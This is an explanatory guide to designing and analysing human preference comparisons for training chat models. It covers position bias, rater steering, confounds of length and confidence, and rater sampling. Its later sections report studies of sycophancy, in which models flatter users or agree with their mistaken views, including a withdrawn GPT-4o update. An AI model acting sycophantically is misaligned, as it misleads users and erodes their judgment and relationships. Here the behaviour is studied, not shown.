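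I think the basic finding is plausible, and something similar could happen with chatbots. A rater who expects a model to make mistakes might prefer answers with more warnings. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters the system's current behavior before they choose. They insist on a representative sample of that behavior, because a developer could otherwise steer the results by choosing which examples to show.

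### Steering raters toward a formula

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes attempts to make people's choices match the assumptions behind an algorithm. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they earned and lost points, then compared short paths through it. An algorithm might be based on the assumption that people prefer the path that collects more points, or that they prefer the path with less "regret", meaning the one whose moves fall less short of the best possible play. A path that heads straight for the goal without collecting coins can earn fewer points than another path but still have less regret.

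In each of three experiments, one group received a nudge toward the points rule, one toward the regret rule and a control group neither:

- **Information:** participants saw each path's points or regret on the screen, with no instruction to use the number.
- **Training:** participants learned to calculate points or regret and practiced choosing by it.
- **Question:** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the points rule or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret rule.

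| Experiment | People per group (points, regret, control) | Closer to the points rule? | Closer to the regret rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39, 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10, 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Question | 9, 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | No significant change |

The last two experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Their tests treated each group's 450 to 500 comparisons as independent observations, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment, only one of whom was in the regret group, and 33 of 60 from the question experiment.

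Two follow-ups showed the limits of steering participants' choices. When participants trained in one game made choices in another, the effect of the points training carried over but the effect of the regret training did not, perhaps because the regret training was too tiring. In a version of the game with random events, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved choices significantly toward a different rule from the one the researchers intended. A developer who rewords a question should therefore test how the new wording affects choices.

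Steering raters can make their choices fit the formula better without improving measurement. If a developer told raters always to pick the longer answer, a simple formula would predict their choices almost perfectly, but the developer would learn nothing about helpfulness. In a milder case from the training experiment, participants trained on the points rule followed it more closely than the control group did, but an algorithm that learned from their choices played the game well less often than one that learned from the control group's. The paper attributes this to a weakness in the points rule, which can leave the underlying rewards ambiguous.

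In most of the other conditions, steering did help the algorithm learn to play well. The researchers could check this because they had set the points themselves. Chatbot answers have no preset points, so a developer would need an outside criterion, such as whether users complete their tasks. Without one, a better fit shows only that raters have become more predictable. That may be enough if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, but a developer who wants the raters' own views is no longer measuring them.

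### Manipulation checks and attention checks

An attention check has the same correct answer for everyone. In the driving study, anyone who was watching should have rejected the crash, whichever video they saw first. The expected answer to a manipulation check differs between groups, because each group received a different instruction or condition. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, then had a language model score the replies for how safe they made the car seem. Replies from people who had seen the crash scored lower, which suggests that the videos changed their beliefs.

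Failing an attention check is evidence about the rater, but when many people fail a manipulation check, the problem is more likely to be the instruction. Dropping those who failed the manipulation check leaves only the people for whom the instruction worked, and they are no longer comparable with the other group.

Timing matters too. Dandekar and colleagues asked about the car's skills before participants made their choices, partly to encourage them to think about its capabilities. The question may therefore have strengthened the effect of the video. Asking afterward avoids this, but people may have forgotten what they believed earlier.

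### A worked example: a new rule on hedging

Suppose the hypothetical project's guidelines do not mention hedging, and the developer adds a rule: "When a fact is well established, prefer the answer that states it without a caveat." The developer randomly assigns 25 raters to the new guidelines and 25 to the old ones.

After their last comparison, all 50 raters answer a comprehension question: "Two answers state the same well-established fact, and one adds that it may be wrong. What do your guidelines tell you to do?" They can choose to prefer the answer with the caveat, prefer the one without it, or use their own judgment because the guidelines do not cover this. The second option is correct under the new guidelines, and the third is correct under the old ones. If they all guessed, about eight of every 25 raters would answer correctly.

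The developer also needs pairs of answers where only the new rule gives raters a reason to prefer one. For the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?", one answer could be "At sea level, ordinary water boils at a temperature of 100 °C" and the other "I could be wrong, but I think water boils at 100 °C". Both are correct and about equally long. Before using a pair, the developer should have other people confirm that the answers don't differ in any other way that would affect the choice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a similar step in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. Three people checked each of 2,480 scenarios, and only the 2,262 that all three approved went to the ten people who made the choices.

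Each rater's 400 comparisons include ten of these pairs and a few pairs about unsettled questions, where a caveat is appropriate. Raters with the old guidelines pick the direct answer 55% of the time, which is their preference without the rule. The table gives possible results for raters with the new guidelines.

| Correct on the comprehension item | Direct answer chosen | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
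| 23 of 25 | 85% | Raters understood the rule and applied it. |
| 23 of 25 | 57% | They understood it but did not apply it. They may disagree with it or forget it while working, so ask for reasons. |
| 9 of 25 | 57% | The instruction did not get through. Rewrite it before judging the rule's effect. |
| 9 of 25 | 85% | The comprehension item may be confusing, or raters may have picked up the rule from examples without being able to state it. Interview a few of them. |
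| 23 of 25 | 85%, and they also reject caveats on unsettled questions | They learned the rule too broadly. Add examples in which a caveat is right. |

If raters with the old guidelines had already picked the direct answer 95% of the time, the rule could have raised that rate by at most five percentage points, and the developer would need pairs with more evenly matched answers to measure its effect.

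These checks also affect how the developer reads the main result. Suppose model A hedges more than model B, and A wins 55% of comparisons under both sets of guidelines. The developer could reasonably conclude that hedging makes little difference to the choice between the models if the check results match the first row. If they match the third, raters never took in the rule, so the project has not tested its effect.

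## Randomizing and counterbalancing the order of answers

Even when raters understand the question, the order of the two answers in a pair, the order of the pairs, and the choice of which pairs each rater sees can all distort the results. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, randomizing which answer appears on the left does not prevent raters from judging all the coding prompts at the end of the day, when they are tired.

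### Which answer appears first

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five raters usually compared each pair of answers. Their combined judgment favored the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. The gap is 5.1 percentage points, and with about 9,100 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce one larger than 1.8 points.

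Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favor what they read last, or that stronger models may have written the second answer more often. The data fit both explanations. Most of the gap comes from pairs in which one answer was only "slightly better". This pattern would appear if position affects close decisions, but also if the models that wrote the second answers were slightly stronger. Raters had also scored each answer for helpfulness before choosing, and the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. This difference could reflect the quality of the answers, but raters could see both answers when they scored them, so position could have affected the scores too.

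Random placement would have put strong models in each position about equally often, so any gap larger than chance would have to come from how raters respond to position. A record of which model wrote each answer would also have helped, because analysts could have compared the same two models in both orders.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), and infer that position bias is low. But annotators leaned toward the first answer on coding prompts (−0.128) and less strongly toward the second on the other prompts, so the leans cancelled out in the average. Position bias is therefore worth checking within each type of prompt.

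Even a small bias matters when placement is uneven. If we count ties as half a vote, the second answer in the 2024 dataset won about 52.5% of the time. Suppose that this was entirely position bias and that it also affects the hypothetical project. Models A and B are equally good, but B's answer comes second in 70% of the 20,000 pairs:

B's share = 0.7 × 52.5% + 0.3 × 47.5% = 51%

B wins 10,200 comparisons. The margin of error is 0.7 points, so the developer wrongly concludes that raters prefer B.

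The simplest remedy for order effects is to randomize the answers' positions separately for every comparison, or to counterbalance them for each rater. With counterbalancing, the software should shuffle the positions instead of alternating them, because raters may notice a regular pattern.

Both methods make the overall comparison between A and B fair, but each pair is still labeled in only one order, and a reward model learns from those labels. The developer could instead show every pair to two raters, one in each order. The same budget would then cover only 10,000 pairs, but position would no longer favor either answer within a pair. Two raters can disagree for reasons unrelated to order, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of position bias. Showing both orders to the same rater avoids differences between people, but the rater may remember the pair and repeat the earlier choice.

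### How strongly position affects human raters

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 75 crowdworkers in 25 groups of three and gave each group a different question. Each rater compared 15 pairs of answers in both orders. Koo and colleagues counted a pair as biased if the rater chose the same position both times, and they report a rate of 20%.

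The 20% for human raters could come from people guessing on close pairs. Someone choosing at random would pick the answer in the first position both times in 25% of pairs, and the answer in the second position both times in another 25%. A clear difference between the two directions, such as 20% for the first position and 5% for the second, would be evidence of a lean, but the paper gives only the worse of the two.

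*PARIKSHA* repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and raters did not particularly favor either option. Position bias among human raters therefore looks small, although none of these studies measures it precisely. Detecting a bias of a percentage point or two takes thousands of comparisons.

Other information on the screen may influence raters more than answer order does. In another experiment by Koo and colleagues, raters saw each pair of answers twice, once with a false note that "85% of people believe that System A is better" and once with the note naming the other system. They followed the note both times in 47% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. An irrelevant remark about one system, such as that it likes apples and oranges, had a weaker effect (35%). Raters chose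 the longer answer 52% of the time, but the test did not hold quality constant. The effect of the false note is a good reason to hide other raters' votes until a rater has chosen.

### Adding position to the Bradley–Terry model

A developer who has already collected unevenly placed data can correct for position in the analysis, as long as each model appeared in both places. Chess statisticians have the same problem because White moves first. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes a solution that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977, which adds a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

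ln(odds of choosing A) = d + b·x

As before, d is the difference between the two scores. The value of x is 1 when A comes first and −1 when A comes second, so a positive b means raters favor the first answer.

Suppose answer A wins 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds of A winning are 0.41 and 0. Their average is d, the preference for A without position bias, and half their difference is b, the position bias. Both are about 0.2. Without position bias, A would win about 55% of the time.

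In the 70% example, B wins 52.5% of comparisons when it comes second and 47.5% when it comes first. The log-odds are 0.1 and −0.1, which average to zero, so the corrected estimate is that the models are equally good. The uneven placement widens the margin of error only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.76 points. But if B had always come second, x would never have varied, and no analysis could have separated the effect of B's quality from that of its position.

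When the data include many different answers, a developer can estimate the order effect, b, by logistic regression. To train a reward model, the developer can add b·x to the score difference in the loss, where x codes the order of the two answers, and learn b along with the scores. The developer can then leave out b·x when scoring new answers.

The formula also implies that position matters most when the answers' scores are close. With b at −0.1, moving an answer from first to second place raises its chance of beating an equally good answer from 47.5% to 52.5%. If the answer leads by 3 points, the same move raises its chance only from 94.8% to 95.7%.

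A single value of b may be too simple. If half the raters favor the first answer and half favor the second, their biases cancel in the average but still affect individual labels. Position effects can also depend on the question. *BioDisco* (2025) fitted a position term to an AI judge's comparisons of scientific hypotheses and found a significant bias toward the first hypothesis for novelty and verifiability, but not for relevance or significance. Glickman's extension lets the effect vary with the strength of the competitors and allows for ties.

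### The sequence of comparisons

Earlier judgments can influence later ones even when positions are balanced. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reanalyzed several sets of labels to see whether each judgment depended on the one before. In one task, crowdworkers read about two events and chose which had happened first. Workers who did not give every item the same label tended to switch labels from one item to the next. Someone with a 50% chance of giving a label after its opposite would have had only about a 38% chance of giving it after the same label.

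Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers may have expected the two labels to even out, a form of the gambler's fallacy. Contrast with the previous item may also have changed how each item looked. A rater who has just picked the left-hand answer four times might similarly feel that the right-hand one is due, though the study did not include comparisons of chatbot answers.

Ratings of translations showed the opposite pattern. A translation scored higher after a good translation than after a bad one, perhaps because raters used their last score as a starting point. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one rater. Averaging 15 raters only reduced it to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every rater a separate random order so that these effects average out. They expect the bias to have little effect on rankings of whole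 translation systems, but warn against training automatic metrics on the biased scores of individual translations. Training a reward model on individual comparisons carries a similar risk.

Among careful raters, the influence of the previous score faded over a batch of 100 sentences, which suggests that they were still settling on a standard at the start. A developer could begin with practice comparisons and discard the results. Fatigue probably builds up during a session, and raters' standards may drift over weeks. Both can distort a comparison of two models if one model's answers appear mainly in later batches. Including answers from both models in every batch prevents this.

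A random order works well for hundreds of separate items. But if a project groups its prompts into a few blocks, chance could put the coding block last for most raters. A Latin square prevents this by arranging the blocks in a grid where each one appears once in every row and once in every column. Suppose each rater in the hypothetical project works through four blocks of 100 comparisons:

| Group | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
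|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Health | Travel | Writing |
| 2 | Health | Writing | Coding | Travel |
| 3 | Writing | Travel | Health | Coding |
| 4 | Travel | Coding | Writing | Health |

The developer randomly assigns 12 or 13 of the 50 raters to each group, so fatigue affects every topic about equally. In this square, each topic comes directly after every other topic exactly once. A simpler square that shifts the same sequence by one place in each row would put health directly after coding in three of the four groups.

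### Which raters judge which pairs

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one vendor supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and another for multilingual prompts. The first vendor's raters mostly called one answer clearly better, while the second vendor's judgments clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced answers of more similar quality. Because different raters judged the two sets of prompts, the data cannot separate these explanations. Having both vendors' raters judge a shared set of English prompts would have helped to distinguish them.

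Random allocation avoids this confound. In the hypothetical project, the developer would shuffle all the pairs and give 400 to each rater. If one rater then picked model A 70% of the time while the others picked it about 50%, an unusual set of pairs would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Some prompts need expertise, and people who cannot program should not be asked to judge code just to achieve balance. If only 15 of the 50 raters can judge code, the developer can allocate the coding pairs randomly among those 15. Any difference between coding and other prompts might then be due to the raters, so the 15 should also judge some of the general prompts. Raters can undo random allocation by skipping pairs, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* allowed when they felt unable to judge. The developer should let them skip but record which pairs they skipped.

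### Order effects in AI judges

Asking an AI judge the same question twice is inexpensive, and testing both orders of the answers has become common. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend it before deploying a judge. Across the 21 models they tested, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 models they tested for consistency, swapping the answers changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of pairs in one benchmark and 17% in a harder one. They had switched off the reasoning mode of several models, so these results may not apply when it is on.

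Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself. High repeatability does not rule out position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, gave three models 27,734 pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair in random order. Gemini 3 Flash chose the second answer 52.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The human choices favored the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time, but the researchers had shuffled the answers after the human raters chose, so this figure does not show whether the raters were biased by the order they saw.

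A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in the tests by Norman and colleagues. On the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it stuck to one position in 795 cases, and that was the second position in 794 of them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that swapping the order changed one model's verdict on nearly 9% of pairs in each of two studies, although the model leaned toward the second option in one study and had almost no average lean in the other. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4% of verdicts, so randomness explains few of these reversals.

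Position can also change how accurate a judge appears. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI judges agreed with human choices 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 69.3% when it came second.

A common correction is to average a judge's probabilities across the two orders, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) does before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. If a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the corrected probability is 55%. This removes the judge's average lean toward one position.

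Averaging the verdicts from both orders cannot recover a preference that the judge did not express. If the verdict flips when the order is reversed, the judge has voted once for each answer. When one answer is better, exactly one of those votes is right, so the judge's accuracy on flipped pairs is always 50%, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explains. The votes average to a tie whether the answers are equally good or the judge missed a large difference between them.

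These ties pull the overall result toward 50%. Suppose order decides 40% of pairs and A wins 80% of the others. A's averaged share is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. The 40% is realistic for older models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzed 27 sets of choices that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 made between human and AI descriptions. The share decided by order ranged from 8% to 84% across the sets, with a median of 40%.

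Dropping the flipped pairs would give A an 80% share, but this probably overstates its lead. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, so the dropped pairs are likely to be the closest ones. A developer could report both shares along with the flip rate, and send flipped pairs to human raters. The same survey describes methods that train judges to give verdicts that are both correct and consistent across orders. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never flips.

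## Separating an answer's quality from its length, confidence and flattery

Counterbalancing stops an answer from winning because of where it appears, but it cannot separate features of the answer itself. If model A's answers are both longer and more accurate than model B's, swapping their positions changes neither difference. Length and accuracy are then confounded, and a developer who finds that raters usually pick the longer answer cannot tell whether they responded to its length or its accuracy.

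*JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare model-written outputs, and the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Raters picked that output 66.9% of the time, which could reflect good judgment, a preference for length or both. The researchers then generated new outputs with the lengths reversed, but concluded that this still could not isolate a length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and writing to a word limit may change the quality.

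A result near 50% can be just as ambiguous. In *SocialArena* (2026), where raters judged role-playing, the longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons. Raters had detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, which may have kept them from relying on length. But the answers were also short, which left less room for length to matter. The 52% that Koo and colleagues found for longer answers is ambiguous too.

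### Varying confidence deliberately

One way to separate confounded features is to vary one of them deliberately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. A fifth condition had no such instruction.

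One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, as a manipulation check. They produced 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs. The paper reports a limit of 200 tasks per person but not the number of raters. The three researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

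| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had been asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The complexity of the language had little effect on the errors they reported (5.1% for simple language and 4.4% for complex).

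The researchers' own figures are less certain. They rest on about 60 outputs per condition, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% comes from roughly 6 errors versus 14. The instructions also changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, and the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. These problems mainly affect the estimated error rates for each style, and do not easily explain why crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive answers.

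In another test, Hosking and colleagues found further evidence that raters struggle to judge accuracy separately from other qualities. They showed raters some answers written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a statement less true.

The evidence about training is much weaker. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but this does not show whether confidence raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues say this suggests that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other parts of their training. A direct test would be to train the same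 starting model with and without RLHF.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing with users or flattering them. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in Anthropic's preference data, where raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and used the labels to predict the raters' choices.

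Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers. The analysis controlled only for the listed features, as GPT-4 judged them, so an answer that agrees with the user might be better in some way that the labels didn't capture.

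Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, one convincingly supporting the misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not allowed to look anything up, and the misconception belonged to an imaginary user. The experiment therefore tested whether people can spot a persuasive falsehood, and provides little evidence about whether they enjoy agreement.

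In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) similarly showed raters flattery meant for someone else. They used a language model to make answers more sycophantic while trying to keep everything else the same. Human raters chose the sycophantic version about half the time, whereas AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The human figure could be off by about 10 points because it comes from 100 pairs with three raters each.

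People respond differently when they are the ones being flattered. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Participants whose behavior the reply endorsed rated its quality 9% to 15% higher than participants whose behavior it disapproved of. They also felt 25% to 62% more "in the right" and were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

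One of these experiments tested endorsing and disapproving replies in both a warm and a neutral style. Style had no significant effect on ratings of quality, so a friendlier tone is unlikely to explain why people preferred the endorsing replies. However, none of the experiments included a reply that neither endorsed nor disapproved, and participants may have disliked disapproval more than they liked flattery.

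In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for sycophantic ones. Participants also perceived more sycophancy at each higher level of validation. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy lacked this check of participants' perceptions.

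Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy with one of four versions of a chatbot. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the version that put accuracy before agreement, and 4.41 with the unmodified chatbot. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic did no better than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users often. The instructions changed agreement and tone together, so participants may have rated the accurate version lower because of how it expressed disagreement.

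None of this establishes that raters' choices made the models sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models at different stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That training includes learning from both example answers and preferences, so either could be responsible.

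### Length and formatting in public rankings

Public rankings use thousands of votes, and their operators now try to correct for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced such a correction for Chatbot Arena and found that the ranking changed. It works like the position term in the previous section:

ln(odds of choosing A) = d + g·s

Here s is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is the strength of the association between length and winning. The scores used to calculate d estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Arena, the ranking's operator, describes similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds a term for loading time, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) adjusts for emotional tone.

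Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots. When they considered bold text alone, a one-standard-deviation difference was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. Adding the other formatting features reduced this to 19%, and adding length and language reduced it to 11%. Much of the apparent effect of bold text therefore came from features that usually accompany it. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds.

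These effects are small on any one vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to 52.6%, and an 8.3% increase raises it to 52.0%. But the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's live ranking, a similar correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with seven capability tests, and adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of the drops was statistically clear. Still, if the adjustment removed only bias, we would expect at least some correlations to rise.

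*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature it measured. People still tended to favor the longer answer when the same model had written both, so differences between models cannot explain that result. The longer answer may also have been more complete, however.

### Choosing between three remedies

Matched pairs, in which two answers are meant to differ in only one feature, test that feature most directly and can correct misleading impressions from ordinary data. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. In matched pairs, jargon was less attractive than those data suggested, and lists were more attractive. But changing only one feature is difficult. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about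 exercise also contains more jargon and recommends 30 minutes a day.

A factorial experiment varies two or more features in every combination. It can show whether the effect of one feature depends on another, as when confidence helps wrong answers more than right ones. Each added feature doubles the number of versions, so testing five requires 32 versions of every answer. Rewriting answers to create these versions can also introduce unintended changes.

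Statistical adjustment uses data a developer already has. But it can correct only for features that someone has measured, and adjusting for length removes real differences in quality whenever better answers happen to be longer. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. For training data, a sensible approach would be to run a small factorial experiment first and use its results to decide whether to adjust.

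### A two-by-two example

Suppose the hypothetical project sets aside 1,000 of its 20,000 comparisons for such an experiment. The developer picks 250 factual prompts with well-established answers and writes four versions of each answer, one for each combination of correct or incorrect and confident or hedged. Each version is compared once with the same reference answer to its prompt. Each of the 50 raters judges 20 of these comparisons, five of each type, and never sees the same prompt twice. The table gives invented rates at which raters choose each version over the reference.

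| | Confident | Hedged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Incorrect | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | |

A main effect is the average effect of one feature across the levels of the other:

- **Correctness:** 75% − 45% = 30 points
- **Confidence:** 70% − 50% = 20 points

The interaction is the difference between the effects of confidence on incorrect and correct answers:

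(60% − 30%) − (80% − 70%) = 20 points

Confidence adds 30 points to an incorrect answer but only 10 to a correct one. Raters favor correct answers by 40 points when both versions hedge, but by only 20 when both are confident. If the comparisons are independent, the margin of error is about 6 points for each main effect and 11 for the interaction.

The pattern also appears in Bradley–Terry scores, where confidence raises the score by about 1.25 for incorrect answers and 0.54 for correct ones. These scores predict that raters would choose the confident incorrect answer over the hedged correct one 39% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices could score confident errors too highly.

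Ordinary data would not show that confidence matters most when the answer is wrong. Suppose that 80% of the confident answers in the main collection are correct, but only 40% of the hedged ones are, and that raters choose at the rates in the table. Confident answers would win 76% of the time and hedged ones 46%. This 30-point gap is 1.5 times the average effect of confidence, because confident answers are also correct more often.

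### Telling a preference from an error

People may have good reasons to prefer longer or more confident answers. In the French votes, being longer by a typical amount went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Both patterns are consistent with people wanting enough detail and then losing interest in more. A developer who penalized length in every answer would make some answers worse.

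Confidence can be useful too, since a caveat on an established fact wastes the reader's time, so the 10-point advantage for confident correct answers in the example may reflect a legitimate preference. The 30-point advantage for confident incorrect answers is harder to defend, because few people who ask a factual question want a false answer. A practical test is whether raters would reverse their choice if they knew more.

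The developer could show raters a fact-check after they choose and let them revise. Raters who switch to the correct answer had made an error by their own standards. Those who keep their original choice may value something else about the answer, and the developer can ask them what it is. Experts can also check which answer is correct without asking raters to reconsider, but this doesn't determine how much tone or detail should count.

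Formatting may matter less once people have engaged with the content. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3.1% higher odds after a longer conversation. The association with varied vocabulary hardly changed. Users decided for themselves whether to continue, however, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. A developer could test the effect of time by randomly giving some raters more of it and requiring them to look up one claim in each answer. Inviting them to search may not be enough, given how many errors the crowdworkers in the assertiveness study missed.

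Users' later satisfaction can reveal answers that sounded good but failed in use, such as a confident repair guide that did not fix the problem. It is less reliable for detecting flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants became more willing to return to the sycophantic model even as they became less willing to repair their relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people also became increasingly less satisfied with human conversation.

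Developers therefore also need to measure outcomes that do not depend on how users feel about the answer. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people used the same four chatbot versions to revise emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. A developer might reasonably choose the version that people find more pleasant for a task like that, but the same choice could leave users worse off in a dispute where they are at fault.

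## Choosing raters and checking that they do the work

The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers might have caught more if they had known the subject better or spent longer on each answer. Developers influence both by how they choose and supervise raters.

### Who supplies the comparisons

A few people can supply most of a preference dataset. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* that about 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback in an Anthropic dataset, and that five supplied half of the feedback in an OpenAI project. Most of the studies they reviewed used fewer than 100 raters, overwhelmingly English speakers in the US aged 25 to 34 with master's degrees. Only nine of 50 papers documented their raters well. The review covers work up to early 2023, so recent datasets may rely less on a few raters.

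Survey statisticians measure this kind of concentration with an effective number of raters:

effective number = 1 / (sum of each rater's squared share of the data)

If 20 people supply 80% of the data, the effective number of raters is at most about 31, however many others share the rest. In the hypothetical project, 50 raters with 400 comparisons each count as 50. If 20 of them made 800 each and the other 30 shared the remaining 4,000, the group would count as 30. Capping the number of comparisons per rater prevents this.

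Several of the same researchers then built a dataset with a very different sample. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models and rate the replies, so that nobody could dominate the data. In the UK and the US, they matched participants to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have filled most of the places. An anonymous ID links each rating to the rater's profile.

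The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Even the census-matched groups differed somewhat from the census. Matching on three traits also cannot make Prolific members resemble people who would never join such a site.

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate a small group picking one model for everyone. They drew between 10 and 100 people at random, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups more often picked a model with lower average ratings. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 White Americans chose at least as well for the whole US sample but worse for participants who were not White, so a choice with a good average rating can still leave a minority worse off. No model was the favorite in more than 45% of the US conversations where it appeared, which suggests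 that even a perfect sample would not produce one model that most people prefer.

### Weighting raters to match a population

Weighting is cheaper than recruiting a new sample. Each rater gets a weight that depends on their group:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Suppose 35 of the 50 raters are under 40 and 15 are older, but the population is split evenly between the two groups. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.71 and each older rater 1.67. If younger raters pick model A 60% of the time and older raters 45%, weighting lowers A's share from 55.5% to 52.5%. To train a reward model, the developer multiplies the loss for each comparison by the rater's weight.

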